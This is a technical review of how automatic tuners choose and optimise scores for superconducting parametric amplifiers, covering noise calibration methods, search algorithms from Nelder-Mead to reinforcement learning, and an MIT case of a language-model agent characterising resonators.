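An automatic tuner requires a number to optimize, and the choice of number largely determines which setting it reaches. An experimenter wants low system noise at the frequencies in use, and a setting that will still work an hour later. No quick measurement captures both, so tuners optimize substitute measures.

### Gain from a test tone

Gain is the easiest thing to measure. A network analyser sends a weak tone through the receiver and compares the output with the input, once with the pump off and once with it on. The difference between the two measurements, in decibels, is the on/off gain. *Systematic Approach for Tuning Flux-driven Josephson Parametric Amplifiers for Stochastic Small Signals* (Kutlu, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) describes a haloscope in South Korea whose software could measure a JPA's gain and correct it in under two seconds.

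The main error in on/off gain comes from the baseline. With its pump off, a TWPA is a long line that absorbs some of the signal, so part of the on/off gain only makes up for the device's own loss. If a TWPA loses 3 dB, as ADMX's did, an on/off gain of 15 dB is a net gain of 12 dB. To find the net gain, experimenters replace the amplifier with a plain connector and measure again. Wiedemann, Kolevatov and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quantum-Limited Readout for the Princeton Axion Search*, needed a separate cooldown of the refrigerator for this, and they estimated the uncertainty at 1 dB because the rest of the wiring may change between cooldowns. A tuner can usually ignore this error because the loss is much the same at every setting of one device, so it hardly affects which setting ranks highest.

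### SNR improvement

SNR improvement is a better guide because it also takes account of noise. Guzzetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Receiver Noise Calibration for ADMX Axion Search*, define it as

SNR improvement = G × P_off / P_on

where P_off and P_on are the noise powers at the receiver's output with the JPA off and on. Suppose the gain is 100 and switching on the JPA makes the output noise eight times as large. The signal has grown 100-fold and the noise eightfold, so the SNR improvement is 12.5, or 11 dB. Dividing the system noise temperature with the JPA off by this number gives the system noise temperature with it on. ADMX's receiver has about 6 K of noise with the JPA off, so in this example it would have about 0.5 K with the JPA on. The measurements take less than a minute.

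The result in kelvin is only as accurate as the figure for the noise with the JPA off. ADMX's semiconductor amplifier has a noise temperature of about 4.2 K, but loss in the components before it raises its effective noise to 6.1 K. Using 4.2 K would underestimate the system noise by almost a third. Malnou, Larson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Low-noise cryogenic microwave amplifier characterization with a calibrated noise source* that estimates of this type tend to be too low for this reason.

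The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues compared their TWPA with a bypass cable. If they had compared it with the same TWPA switched off, the improvement would have looked larger, because the device's own loss would have weakened the baseline signal.

### Hot and cold loads

A resistor emits an amount of noise that depends only on its temperature and the frequency, so it can serve as a known input. In photons, vacuum noise included, the amount is

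N = ½ coth(hf/2kT)

In the Y-factor method, the operator connects the receiver to a hot resistor, records the output noise power, switches to a cold resistor and records it again. Y is the hot power divided by the cold power, and the receiver's added noise is

N_add = (N_hot − Y·N_cold)/(Y − 1)

*DC-powered broadband quantum-limited microwave amplifier* (2025) describes a setup with resistors at about 0.066 K and 0.9 K. At 6 GHz they would emit 0.51 and 3.15 photons. If the output is three times as large with the hot resistor as with the cold one, the formula gives (3.15 − 3 × 0.51)/2 = 0.81 photons of added noise.

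That would be correct for a semiconductor amplifier, but it is badly wrong for most parametric amplifiers, and Malnou and colleagues call this a major pitfall. The resistor also emits noise at the idler frequency, which the amplifier mixes into the signal, so heating the resistor raises the output about twice as much as the formula assumes. In this example, the 0.81 photons are only half of the noise above the quantum limit. The full excess is 1.6 photons, and the unavoidable half photon from a cold idler brings the added noise to 2.1. Someone who forgot the idler would report a figure 2.6 times too low.

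Measuring an amplifier's noise accurately also requires knowing the hot resistor's temperature accurately. In *A Near Quantum Limited Sub-GHz TiN Kinetic Inductance Traveling Wave Parametric Amplifier* (2024), an uncertainty of 50 mK in that temperature made the system noise uncertain by a quarter of a photon. A resistor in poor thermal contact with its mount makes the amplifier look noisier than it is, according to *Characterizing cryogenic amplifiers with a matched temperature-variable noise source* (2020).

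Switching between two resistors is fairly quick, but two points always lie on a straight line, so they can't show whether the amplifier began to compress between them. Many experimenters instead heat a single resistor through a series of temperatures and fit a line to the output. The temperature has to settle at each step, so ADMX's version takes a couple of hours.

### A tunnel junction as a noise source

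A shot-noise tunnel junction can do the same job much faster. Electrons cross its thin barrier at random, which produces noise that depends on the voltage. Once the voltage is high enough, the noise is eV/2hf photons, where e is the electron's charge, so at 6 GHz every 50 microvolts adds about one photon.

The noise can change within nanoseconds, while noise from a heated resistor takes minutes to change. At a single frequency, Malnou and colleagues swept the full voltage range 20 times a second. For a spectrum from 3.5 to 8.5 GHz, they averaged for about three minutes at each voltage, so ten voltages would take about half an hour.

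The main source of error is loss between the junction and the amplifier. The junction's packaging and the component that feeds in the voltage together lost 0.5 to 1 dB over most of the band. *Josephson Array Mode Parametric Amplifier* (2019) adds that some noise never leaves the junction if the junction's impedance does not match the line's. ADMX has not adopted these junctions, partly because they are hard to buy or make.

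### Why tuners use the fast measurements

A tuner can measure gain and SNR improvement at every setting because both are ratios and don't need a known input. However, they don't give the noise in photons or kelvin. The absolute methods do, but Wiedemann and colleagues spent four hours on each pump setting, and at that rate comparing 50 settings would take more than eight days.

ADMX combines the two by calibrating the receiver with the JPA off, which takes hours, and then measuring the SNR improvement in every data-taking cycle. This works because the later amplifiers are much less sensitive than the JPA to vibration and small temperature changes. An error in the receiver calibration multiplies the calculated noise at every setting by the same factor, so it makes the values in kelvin wrong but doesn't change which setting is best.

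Kutlu and colleagues found that, among settings of their JPA with equal gain, the noise temperature was lowest where the pump power was lowest. Their software could therefore look for the desired gain at the least pump power, without measuring noise each time. The evidence is somewhat limited, because they checked the rule at only a few flux biases, as noise takes much longer to measure than gain.

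### ADMX's calibration

Guzzetti and colleagues, including Boutan and four other PNNL researchers, calibrated ADMX's receiver during its search for axions of 4.54 to 5.41 µeV (about 1.1 to 1.3 GHz). They compared several methods at 1,280 MHz.

With the JPA off, they switched the receiver from the cavity to a resistor, heated the resistor to between 0.5 and 1 K, and let it cool. The fit gave the 6.1 ± 0.2 K of effective noise from the semiconductor amplifier. They then measured the same amplifier through the cavity while the temperature of the whole apparatus changed, which gave the 4.2 K. The ratio of the two figures implies that 68% of the signal power from the cavity reaches that amplifier, in reasonable agreement with the 64% inferred from measurements before the run.

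The measurements with the JPA on took more care. After switching to the resistor, the team waited a few minutes for the JPA's temperature to settle, looked for a good gain, and tried small changes in bias current and pump power. If the gain fluctuated too much, they looked for another setting. They chose stability over the highest gain because they would not retune during the measurement. They heated the resistor to only about 0.2 K because more noise could saturate the JPA. They divided out the remaining gain changes.

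In February the JPA's effective noise was 0.139 K at a gain of 15.8 dB, and in June it was 0.143 K at 18.1 dB, with uncertainties of about 0.02 K. So the noise was stable over four months, and the 2.3 dB increase in gain didn't visibly change it.

But with the cavity connected, the JPA's effective noise was 0.372 K, more than two and a half times as much as with the resistor. The team doesn't know why. The cavity reflects most frequencies, whereas the resistor absorbs them, so the JPA may interact with it differently. Some components were also up to 85 mK warmer during the cavity measurement, and the JPA may be noisier when warm. Kutlu and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem, in which switching between the noise source and the cavity changed the gain by 1 to 2 dB.

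This is the study's most important result for a tuner. A setting optimised on a clean resistor may not be the best one for the cavity, and the noise measured on the resistor may be far too low. SNR improvement avoids this problem because the team can measure it with the cavity connected. In that configuration, it gave system noise temperatures that differed from the direct fits by 21 to 45 mK on average.

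### Princeton's calibration

The Princeton Axion Search will look for axions between 200 and 500 MHz. Wiedemann and colleagues tested a kinetic-inductance TWPA made of titanium nitride for use as the search's first amplifier. Semiconductor amplifiers add about 100 photons of noise at these frequencies but only about 10 at the idler's 2.1 to 2.6 GHz, so the team reads out the idler instead of the signal. The idler input has its own cold line, so heating the noise source doesn't affect that input.

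The source was an attenuator on a heated copper stage. The team stepped it through 12 temperature settings between 80 and 315 mK, first up and then down, and waited 20 minutes at each. Going in both directions would have exposed drift or slow heating, and they found neither. The amplifier's gain changed by no more than 0.05 dB over a typical four-hour test, so gain changes did not distort the fitted line.

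Choosing the right pump frequency for each part of the band kept the added noise between 2.5 and 3.5 photons over nearly all of the range from 300 to 700 MHz. The uncertainty was 0.25 to 0.33 photons, mostly from the thermometer. The results exclude a gap near 580 MHz because the gain at that pump frequency showed hysteresis. They don't yet show how much of the noise comes from the amplifier and how much from loss in front of it.

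More pump power reduced the noise only up to a point. At a peak gain of 12 dB, the later amplifiers still contributed a good deal of noise. Raising the peak gain to 30 dB widened the low-noise band, but the minimum noise levelled off at 2.5 photons. Adding a circulator before the amplifier, as many haloscopes do, roughly doubled the noise, which still stayed within the experiment's target.

### How a good score can mislead

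The highest gain does not guarantee low noise, or even useful amplification. Janssen, Faramarzi and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic-Field and Temperature Limits of a Kinetic-Inductance Traveling-Wave Parametric Amplifier*, warmed their device and re-optimised the pump at each temperature. The gain held at around 12 dB up to 4 K, but the SNR improvement fell steadily and dropped below 0 dB above 2.5 K, so at 3 K the receiver would have had a better SNR without the amplifier. An agent rewarded for gain, like the one trained on this kind of device, would still have earned nearly the maximum reward. A magnetic field perpendicular to the chip had a similar effect. The SNR improvement started to drop steeply at about 50 millitesla, while the gain did so only at about 60.

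A JPA close to self-oscillation can look excellent on both measures. At 42 dB of gain, noise from the later amplifiers hardly matters, so the SNR improvement at the centre of the band is as high as it can get. But the band is very narrow at that gain, and according to the ideal formula, a pump drift of 0.01 dB changes the gain by 1.3 dB. A one-second test at a single frequency would miss both problems.

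Compression can make the measured noise too high or too low. The calibration source can saturate a JPA, as it did at ORGAN and, at high gain, in *Characterization of a flux-driven Josephson parametric amplifier with near quantum-limited added noise* (2021). Malnou and colleagues' JPA lost 1 dB of gain with only 2.1 photons of noise at its input. When they ignored this, the fitted noise kept growing as they included more of the data, which would have made a good setting look bad. After correcting for the lost gain, they put the added noise between 0.85 and 1.1 photons.

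A stronger test tone can also increase the SNR improvement. Lilja and colleagues measured an increase of about 1 dB, even where the gain had already begun to fall. They suspect that the tone suppresses some of the amplified vacuum noise. A faint axion signal would not have this effect. *High-Efficiency, Low-Loss Floquet-mode Traveling Wave Parametric Amplifier* (2025) also reports that the SNR improvement held up to higher powers than the gain did, although in conventional TWPAs the SNR improvement usually falls first. A tuner therefore can't infer the SNR improvement from the gain, or the gain from the SNR improvement. Amplifiers later in the chain can compress too. *Gate-tunable kinetic inductance parametric amplifier* (2023) reports slightly different settings for the highest gain and the highest SNR improvement, and suggests that a room-temperature amplifier near its limit may have caused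 the difference.

Finally, the device may change partway through a measurement. Janssen and colleagues occasionally got an SNR improvement larger than the gain, which makes no sense because switching on the amplifier should not reduce the output noise. The device had jumped to another state after they measured the gain but before they measured the noise. These jumps were rare, but a tuner that keeps the highest score recorded is prone to selecting the false scores they produce.

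### A sample score

Janssen and colleagues used the average SNR improvement from 4 to 8 GHz as their score, which favours a wide band as well as low noise. One could add penalties for the failures above:

score = I − C − R − D

All four terms are in decibels:

- I is the SNR improvement, averaged over the band in use.
- C is the gain lost when the test tone is as strong as the strongest expected signal.
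- R is the ripple, the difference between the highest and lowest gain in the band.
- D is the change in gain when the pump power rises by 0.05 dB.

The table applies this to an ideal JPA with a 20 MHz band at 20 dB of gain, used over 5 MHz. It assumes 6 K of system noise with the JPA off, and 0.3 K plus 6 K/G with it on. It also assumes that the strongest signal drains 0.02 dB from the pump at a gain of 20 dB, and that this drain grows in proportion to the output power.

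| Change in pump power | Gain | I | C | R | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 dB | 16.7 dB | 11.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| none | 20 dB | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| +0.4 dB | 25.3 dB | 12.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| +0.8 dB | 42 dB | 13.0 | 11.7 | 8.6 | 10.4 | −17.7 |

A tuner that maximised gain or SNR improvement alone would choose the last row. The combined score is highest at 20 dB, where the SNR improvement is only 0.8 dB lower than in the last row. Each penalty needs only a few more gain measurements.

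The weights are a judgement call. Doubling all three penalties would move the choice to 16.7 dB. Someone reading several qubits through one amplifier might increase the weight on compression, whereas a haloscope that retunes every few minutes could tolerate more drift. *An rf-SQUID-based traveling-wave parametric amplifier with -84 dBm input saturation power* (2025) shows the same trade-off in a real device, where increasing the pump power raised the gain but lowered the power the amplifier could handle, until the gain reached its maximum.

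Some faults should disqualify a setting regardless of its score. These include an output tone when there is no input, a gain that depends on whether the pump power was rising or falling, and an SNR improvement greater than the gain. Heating can also be disqualifying, and Janssen and colleagues capped the pump power to keep their refrigerator below 50 mK.

### What to ask about a claimed result

Malnou and colleagues suspect that people expect a good parametric amplifier to be quantum-limited, and that this is why most published measurements find that it is. They argue that no practical receiver can reach the limit once the loss in its necessary components counts. A reader of any claim about a tuner could ask:

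- Is the baseline the same amplifier switched off, or a bypass cable?
- Does the noise figure cover the whole receiver, or did the team subtract the loss in cables and circulators?
- Did noise from the calibration source also enter at the idler frequency, and did the analysis allow for it?
- How close did the test tone and the hot load come to compressing the amplifier?
- Did the team check the final setting with the real cavity or qubit connected?
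- Did they also judge it by a measurement that the tuner was not trying to improve?
- How long did the setting last before it needed adjusting?
- Is the improvement larger than the error? With Princeton's uncertainty of about 0.3 photons, a gain of 0.2 photons from better tuning would be hard to tell from nothing.

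## Which algorithms can find the best setting?

Suppose an amplifier has three controls and the operator wants to try 50 values of each. That makes 125,000 settings. At one second per measurement, trying them all takes about 35 hours, and the amplifier may drift before the search ends. One second is only enough for a quick look at the gain. At one minute per measurement, the same search would take 87 days.

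In *Automated characterisation and operational insights of superconducting travelling wave parametric amplifiers* (2024), Wood, Klimovich and Tan came close to doing this with a kinetic-inductance TWPA, whose three controls are pump frequency, pump power and a direct bias current. The first sweep covered a range of more than 209,000 settings. At about 1.5 seconds per setting, measuring every one would have taken three and a half days, but the software skipped the higher powers and currents once the device stopped superconducting. It also cut the power so quickly that the device stayed below 20 mK, whereas manual tuning regularly warmed it to about 100 mK.

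Even that sweep, which changed the pump frequency in steps of 50 MHz, was too coarse. Finer sweeps showed performance rising and falling about every 8 MHz, probably because the pump reflects inside the device, so a map of the results has many separate peaks. The finer sweeps also found better settings, but some of these were fragile. Near the point where superconductivity breaks down, changing the bias current by 5 microamps was enough to reshape the gain curve.

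### A table of good settings

An exhaustive search makes more sense if the operator can reuse the results. Kutlu and colleagues mapped their JPA's gain against pump frequency and pump power at a series of flux biases, typically producing 341 maps. Covering 120 MHz took about 12 hours. For each 10 kHz slice of the band and each range of gain, the software then stored the setting with the lowest pump power.

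During the axion search, the software looked up the setting for the cavity's new frequency and adjusted the pump power until the gain was within 0.4 dB of 20 dB. The search covered 110 MHz in steps of 20 kHz, or about 5,500 steps. The twelve hours of mapping come to about 8 seconds per step, and the final adjustment added less than 2 seconds to each.

The table lasts for a whole cooldown, typically more than a month. The adjustment corrects small drifts in pump power, but not every problem. If the shielding trapped some magnetic flux, for instance, every flux bias in the table would be slightly wrong, and the operator might have to measure the maps again. Tables from separate cooldowns gave nearly identical noise temperatures, which shows that the method is repeatable, though an old table might still fail in a new cooldown.

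### Local search

A local search starts from a reasonable setting and moves towards better ones nearby. The usual choice for these amplifiers is the Nelder-Mead algorithm, which dates from 1965. With two controls, it keeps three settings, which form a triangle on a map of the controls. It then repeats these steps:

1. Measure the score at each corner and find the worst corner, w.
2. Find the midpoint c of the other two corners, and try the point on the far side, c + (c − w).
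3. If that is the best point so far, try going twice as far.
4. If it is still poor, try a point only half as far from c.
5. If that fails too, shrink the whole triangle towards its best corner.

The triangle moves uphill and contracts around a peak. With three controls, the triangle becomes a pyramid with four corners. The algorithm needs a starting point close enough to a good setting, but it doesn't need training data or a model of the amplifier.

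Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter optimization of Josephson parametric amplifiers using a heuristic search algorithm*, used it on a real JPA for an axion search. They adjusted the flux bias and pump power to minimise the system noise temperature. They based the starting triangle on earlier measurements of the approximate flux bias and pump power needed at each frequency. At every new point, the software repeated the gain measurement with a test tone 3 dB weaker. If the gain rose by more than 10%, the JPA was saturating, so the software lowered the pump power by 0.01 dB and checked again.

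Ten iterations were enough and took two to three minutes. The team ran about 530 searches, one every 200 kHz from 5.244 to 5.350 GHz. The gain stayed around 20 dB, and the system noise was about 1.5 photons, compared with a quantum limit of 1 counted the same way. The algorithm also found usable settings near 5.275 GHz, where the JPA behaved oddly, probably because of an impedance mismatch.

Search time depends almost entirely on the measurement. *Millisecond-Scale Calibration and Benchmarking of Superconducting Qubits* (2026) describes running Nelder-Mead directly on the control electronics to set the frequency and strength of a qubit's readout pulse. It converged in a tenth of a second, after 20 iterations.

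Noise is a problem because the algorithm keeps the best corner it has measured, so a corner with a lucky reading can stay in the triangle for a long time. Once the triangle is so small that the real differences across it are smaller than the measurement error, its moves are more or less random. To fix this, the operator can average for longer or remeasure the best corner. Slow drift is easier to handle, because the operator can rerun the search from the last good setting.

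HAYSTAC has an even simpler way to follow drift in the flux bias. Al Kenany and colleagues describe a circuit that makes the flux bias oscillate slightly. If the bias is off its best value, the gain oscillates at the same frequency, and the phase of that oscillation depends on whether the bias is too high or too low. The circuit uses that phase to correct the bias current, without a computer search. It has to be off while the network analyser measures the gain curve, because both need the same test tone.

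The main weakness of local search is that it can stop on a minor peak. Janssen and colleagues described the scores of their kinetic-inductance TWPA, plotted against pump frequency and power, as a "chaotic landscape". They still used Nelder-Mead, but ran it from several starting points at each temperature and magnetic field. Slightly different starts gave consistent results, which is good evidence that the peaks were robust but doesn't rule out a higher peak elsewhere. In *Magnetic-field dependence of a Josephson traveling-wave parametric amplifier* (2024), the same algorithm kept the peak of the smoothed gain curve steady up to 60 millitesla while the amplifying band moved by 2 GHz.

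### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is useful when each measurement is slow because it uses all previous measurements to choose the next setting to test, whereas Nelder-Mead discards most of them.

It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at settings nobody has tried and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The main assumption is that settings close together have similar scores. For a setting x, the predicted score μ and its variance s² are

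μ(x) = m + kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

s²(x) = v − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here y is the list of scores measured so far, and m and v are the mean and variance assumed for the score before any measurement. K holds the assumed covariances between the measured settings, k holds those between the measured settings and x, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted average in which nearby measurements count most. The uncertainty is small near measured settings and grows with distance from them.

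The algorithm also needs a rule for choosing the next setting. A common one is to pick the setting with the highest "upper confidence bound", μ + 2s, where μ is the predicted score and s is the uncertainty in that prediction. Either a high predicted score or high uncertainty can raise the bound, so the rule balances improving on known good settings with exploring new ones.

The numbers in this example are invented. The control is pump power, which ranges from 0 to 4 dB above a reference level in steps of 0.5 dB, and the score is in decibels. Before any measurement, the model predicts a score of 8 dB at every setting, with a standard deviation of 3 dB. The scores at two settings d decibels apart have a correlation of e^(−d²/2), and the measurement error is 0.3 dB. The loop starts by measuring both ends of the range. The score is 6.0 at a pump power of 0 dB, where there is too little gain,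 and 4.0 at 4 dB, where the amplifier is too close to self-oscillation.

| Next pump power | Predicted score | Upper bound | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 dB | 7.2 ± 2.9 | 13.1 | 11.0 |
| 1.5 dB | 10.4 ± 1.3 | 13.0 | 9.7 |
| 2.5 dB | 10.4 ± 0.9 | 12.2 | 12.0 |
| 2.5 dB again | 11.8 ± 0.3 | 12.4 | stop |

The loop tries 2 dB first because it is far from both known points. The low end scored better than the high end, so the prediction for 1.5 dB is higher than the one for 2.5 dB (10.4 against 9.9), and the loop tries 1.5 dB next. The score there is lower than predicted. This suggests that the score rises with power in this region, so the prediction for 2.5 dB increases to 10.4. The loop tries 2.5 dB and measures 12.0. It then stops because no other setting has an upper bound as high as that of 2.5 dB. The closest alternative at higher power, 3 dB, has a prediction of 10.4 ± 0.7 and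 an upper bound of 11.8.

The model-guided search needed five measurements, while a full sweep would have needed nine. That saving matters little with one control, but each added control multiplies the number of measurements in a full sweep, and the model-guided search can skip most of the extra settings.

The formula includes the measurement error, so one lucky reading does less harm than it does in Nelder-Mead. For instance, the model lowered the 12.0 reading to 11.8. To handle drift, a programmer can treat time as another input, so that old measurements gradually lose their influence.

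The method fails when its assumptions about smoothness are wrong. If the true score had a peak of 13 at 3 dB, much narrower than the model allows for, the loop above would never find it. On Wood and colleagues' amplifier, a model built for scores that vary smoothly over 100 MHz of pump frequency would treat the comb's 8 MHz teeth as measurement error. Hysteresis, which Wiedemann and colleagues saw at one pump frequency, is also a problem because the model assumes one true score per setting and would average two different states of the device.

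There appears to be no published case of Bayesian optimisation tuning a physical JPA or TWPA, but it does work on related hardware. *Automating Sensor Characterization with Bayesian Optimization* (2025) combines it with an automated test station to set the operating parameters of a low-noise image sensor. Lidiak's *Increasing Robustness of QPU Callibration with Bayesian Optimization* uses it to calibrate gates on a superconducting quantum processor, because data from such processors is scarce and costly.

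### Designing an amplifier in simulation

The closest case involving a TWPA is a design tool. Palumbo, Alocco and colleagues (2025), in *JCO*, used Bayesian optimisation to choose seven design parameters of a simulated line of 360 cells, including junction size and the thickness of an insulating layer. The score rewarded good impedance and phase matching and penalised an unwanted tone at twice the pump frequency. They then ran a more detailed simulation at about nine pump strengths, and the best gave a gain of about 20 dB, with several ripples.

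Nobody can change the junctions of a finished chip, so this is not live tuning. It is also weak evidence that Bayesian optimisation saves time, because the optimisation took about 2 hours but followed 22 hours of simulations on a regular grid. The parameter ranges in the paper give 38,720 combinations, which would take about 21.5 hours at 2 seconds each, so the tool seems to have simulated the entire grid before the optimiser refined the result.

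### Neural networks trained on examples

A supervised neural network learns from examples with known answers. For an amplifier, the input could be a measured gain curve, and the answer could be the change in flux bias and pump power that would correct it. Once trained, the network can propose a setting from a single measurement in a fraction of a second.

The hard part is collecting the examples, though simulation can sometimes provide them. NIST's *To Tune Up Your Quantum Computer, Better Call an AI Mechanic* describes a 2020 project on quantum dots, tiny traps for electrons that can serve as qubits. The team simulated thousands of measurement images overnight, trained a network to recognise them, and used it to tune a real pair of dots within certain constraints. Training on a simulated amplifier would be riskier, because the real device may behave differently. Wood and colleagues calculated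 that a film with 5% more surface resistivity than intended can have a very different gain curve, and theory had not predicted the comb. Sweeps of the real device would be better training data, but a lab that has them could make a look-up table instead.

A network trained on noisy examples tolerates ordinary noise but is much less dependable in conditions that the examples didn't include. According to Boutan's slides for the Hawaii talk, *Exploring AI/ML tools for axion dark matter detection* (2025), these amplifiers often behave differently every cooldown, so a network trained in one may suggest poor settings in the next. It would usually do so without warning, unlike a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data.

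Networks may be more useful for detecting what has changed. Boutan's team at PNNL has used circulators, which most of these receivers already contain, as sensors. A circulator's microwave response changes with temperature and magnetic field, and the team trained a network to infer the temperature from that response, using ordinary thermometer readings as the correct answers.

Drift detection can also be very simple. In *Non-classical microwave-optical photon pair generation with a chip-scale transducer* (2023), the experimenters periodically sent a weak test signal through their TWPA and calculated a statistic that equals 1 if the amplifier responds linearly. If the result differed from 1 by more than one standard deviation, they stopped and repeated their sweep of pump frequency and power. That threshold is strict, because with normally distributed errors about a third of the checks would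 fail even if nothing had changed.

### Reinforcement learning

At each step of reinforcement learning, a program receives a state, takes an action and gets a reward. For an amplifier, the state might be the present settings, the latest gain curve and the temperature. An action might be to raise the pump power by 0.1 dB, and the reward might be the resulting change in SNR improvement. Training adjusts the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to maximise the total reward

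R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of successive steps and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because later rewards count, the policy can include steps that don't help immediately, such as lowering the pump power first in order to leave a hysteretic state.

Boutan's slides describe a PNNL reinforcement learning agent for tuning "non-linear superconducting devices" by adjusting bias current, pump power and pump frequency. The plan was to let the agent choose which measurements to make and in what order, and to reward it for high gain, low noise and stability. *ML-HEQUPP* describes a reward based only on gain, but the two accounts may well describe the same agent at different stages.

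In May 2025 the results were preliminary. The team had trained the agent on recorded low-temperature data, and operating the system live was the "next step". The slides also report more than 15 dB of wideband, quantum-noise-limited gain in a 1-tesla field, but it isn't clear whether the agent or a person found that setting. It also isn't public whether the system in the October 2026 report was developed from this agent.

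Recorded data lets an agent practise thousands of times without using the refrigerator. However, a fixed table always returns the same result for the same setting, so the agent can't learn about drift or hysteresis unless the recordings include them. It may also learn to exploit errors in the data, such as the false scores that Janssen and colleagues saw when their device changed state.

Training on the live device avoids this but takes many measurements. The best figures come from a different task, calibrating the gates of a superconducting quantum processor. Quantum Machines, which makes control equipment, collaborated with Academia Sinica in Taiwan and reports that an agent calibrated a two-qubit gate in about 25 seconds, compared with about 15 minutes by hand. The agent used TD3, a publicly available reinforcement learning algorithm. In each iteration, it proposed values for the gate's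 controls, the equipment ran the experiment 100 times, and the agent received the average fidelity (how close the result was to the ideal one) as its reward.

The calibration took about 1,000 iterations of 25 milliseconds each. The resulting settings performed as well as the reference calibration, and sometimes better. In a harder test, the agent adjusted 12 parameters of a five-qubit circuit together and raised the fidelity from about 4% to about 77% in two to three minutes.

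Reinforcement learning was compared with a person working through a sequence of sweeps, so the result doesn't show that it is faster than another automatic method. A good part of the speed comes from the direct link between the controller and the computer, which the company sells. *AI-Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Parameter Calibration of Superconducting QPUs*, a conference abstract by Lee, Wu and colleagues about their own work, describes a comparison with a traditional "calibration tree" (an automated sequence of steps) but gives no times.

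The agent also had to relearn the settings after each drift. In this experiment it therefore did much the same job as an optimiser, proposing settings and receiving scores. Nelder-Mead or Bayesian optimisation could have replaced it.

An agent would learn more slowly on an amplifier. A run of 1,000 iterations takes 25 minutes at 1.5 seconds per measurement, but almost 17 hours at a minute each. ADMX retunes its JPA every 10 to 15 minutes, so an agent for a haloscope would have to do nearly all its learning beforehand.

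### Would a simple optimiser do as well?

Existing algorithms can probably find the best setting for a single JPA with two or three controls. *Design and characterization of a lumped element single-ended superconducting microwave parametric amplifier* (2013) describes a software algorithm that tuned a JPA to its best point every 50 MHz from 5 to 7 GHz. The script in *Flux-driven Josephson parametric amplifier for sub-GHz frequencies* (2018) raises the pump power until the JPA oscillates, lowers it by 0.15 dB, and then steps the pump frequency to find the available gain. A person may still have to run the amplifier by hand first to choose the control ranges.

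Companies now sell this kind of automation. Zurich Instruments, for example, offers a ready-made workflow called *TWPA Tune-Up* and advertises automated monitoring and re-optimisation for a commercial TWPA. Fairly little work on real amplifiers has been published, but nearly all of it uses simple methods.

The choice of score alone can greatly affect which setting a search finds. Kim, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Pump Conditions of Parametric Amplifiers for Fast Multiplexed Readout*, swept the pump frequency and power of a TWPA that read out five qubits at once. They rejected the setting with the highest average SNR improvement because it left two qubits below 6 dB. Of the rest, the setting with the highest average needed 1,280 nanoseconds to read all five qubits, because one of them was slow. They then chose the setting that was best for the slow qubit, with a pump frequency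 only 17 MHz higher and 0.6 dB less power. The readout time fell to 960 nanoseconds with no significant change in average accuracy. The average SNR improvement also fell, so even a better algorithm for maximizing that average would have missed this setting.

| Work | Amplifier | Method | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutlu and colleagues | JPA | Look-up table, then pump-power correction | About 12 hours of mapping, then under 2 seconds per retune | 20 dB of gain across 110 MHz |
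| Kim, Jeong and colleagues | JPA | Nelder-Mead | 10 iterations, 2 to 3 minutes per frequency | About 20 dB of gain, 1.5 photons of system noise |
| Wood and colleagues | Kinetic-inductance TWPA | Coarse and fine sweeps | Ranges of 60,000 to 209,000 settings, 1.5 seconds each | 15 to 20 dB of gain over about 3 GHz |
| Janssen and colleagues | Kinetic-inductance TWPA | Nelder-Mead from several starts | Repeated at each temperature and magnetic field | About 12 dB of gain up to 4 K |
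| Kim, Dai and colleagues | TWPA with five qubits | Sweep of pump frequency and power | One sweep, scored in two ways | Readout time cut from 1,280 to 960 nanoseconds |

These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the devices and goals differ. No published test seems to compare a learned agent with Nelder-Mead or a look-up table on the same amplifier. A fair test would judge each method by the same score, allow each the same measurement time, and count the time spent collecting training data.

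More elaborate algorithms are easier to justify for a TWPA with a comb of narrow peaks, or for a detector with many cavities and amplifiers that affect one another. A grid search is impractical there, and local search is likely to get stuck. Bayesian optimisation seems the natural next method to try, at least while the number of controls is modest. Reinforcement learning could be worth the training if the same policy worked across cooldowns and devices, but nobody appears to have shown this for these amplifiers.

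## What can a language-model agent add?

Before an optimiser can start, somebody has to choose the controls, their ranges, the measurement and the score, and write software to connect them. A language-model agent could do some of this work, because it can read instructions, write code, look at plots and decide what to measure next.

There appears to be no published case of a language-model agent tuning a parametric amplifier, and there is no public information on whether PNNL's system uses a language model. The closest evidence comes from three groups that let agents run experiments on superconducting circuits and from a company that had one work on a laser.

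### How an agent runs an instrument

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act on an instrument. That software runs the model's code or carries out its commands, such as "set pump power" and "measure gain", and returns the results as text or images. The model then writes the next step, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or a person stops it.

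Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Case Study*, describe an agent at MIT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked through a notebook that controls the laboratory's instruments, and it could see the plots, raw data and logs. One task was to find six readout resonators on a chip that nobody had measured before:

1. The agent swept a probe tone from about 7.25 to 7.8 GHz and picked out six small dips from a much more uneven background.
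2. It noticed that they were 85 to 100 MHz apart, a regular spacing that fits a design with six resonators, and labelled them provisionally.
3. It swept the probe power at each dip. A real resonator shifts when the probe becomes strong enough to excite its qubit, and all six did. This also showed which powers were usable.
4. It judged these sweeps too noisy for measuring the width of each resonance, so it took a finer scan of each before saving the results.

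An ordinary script could run any of these sweeps. The agent contributed by deciding that the dips were resonators and that the data wasn't yet good enough. Someone starting up an unfamiliar amplifier makes similar decisions, such as whether a bump in the gain curve is real amplification or a reflection.

The MIT group spent several months working out what information the model needed to do this. It settled on descriptions of the set-up and chip, the source code of the lab's software, and a written "skill" for each measurement. Each skill contains template code, the calibrations that must come first, common physical causes of failure, and example plots of good and bad results. A skill for amplifiers could include the rule that an SNR improvement larger than the gain is a false reading.

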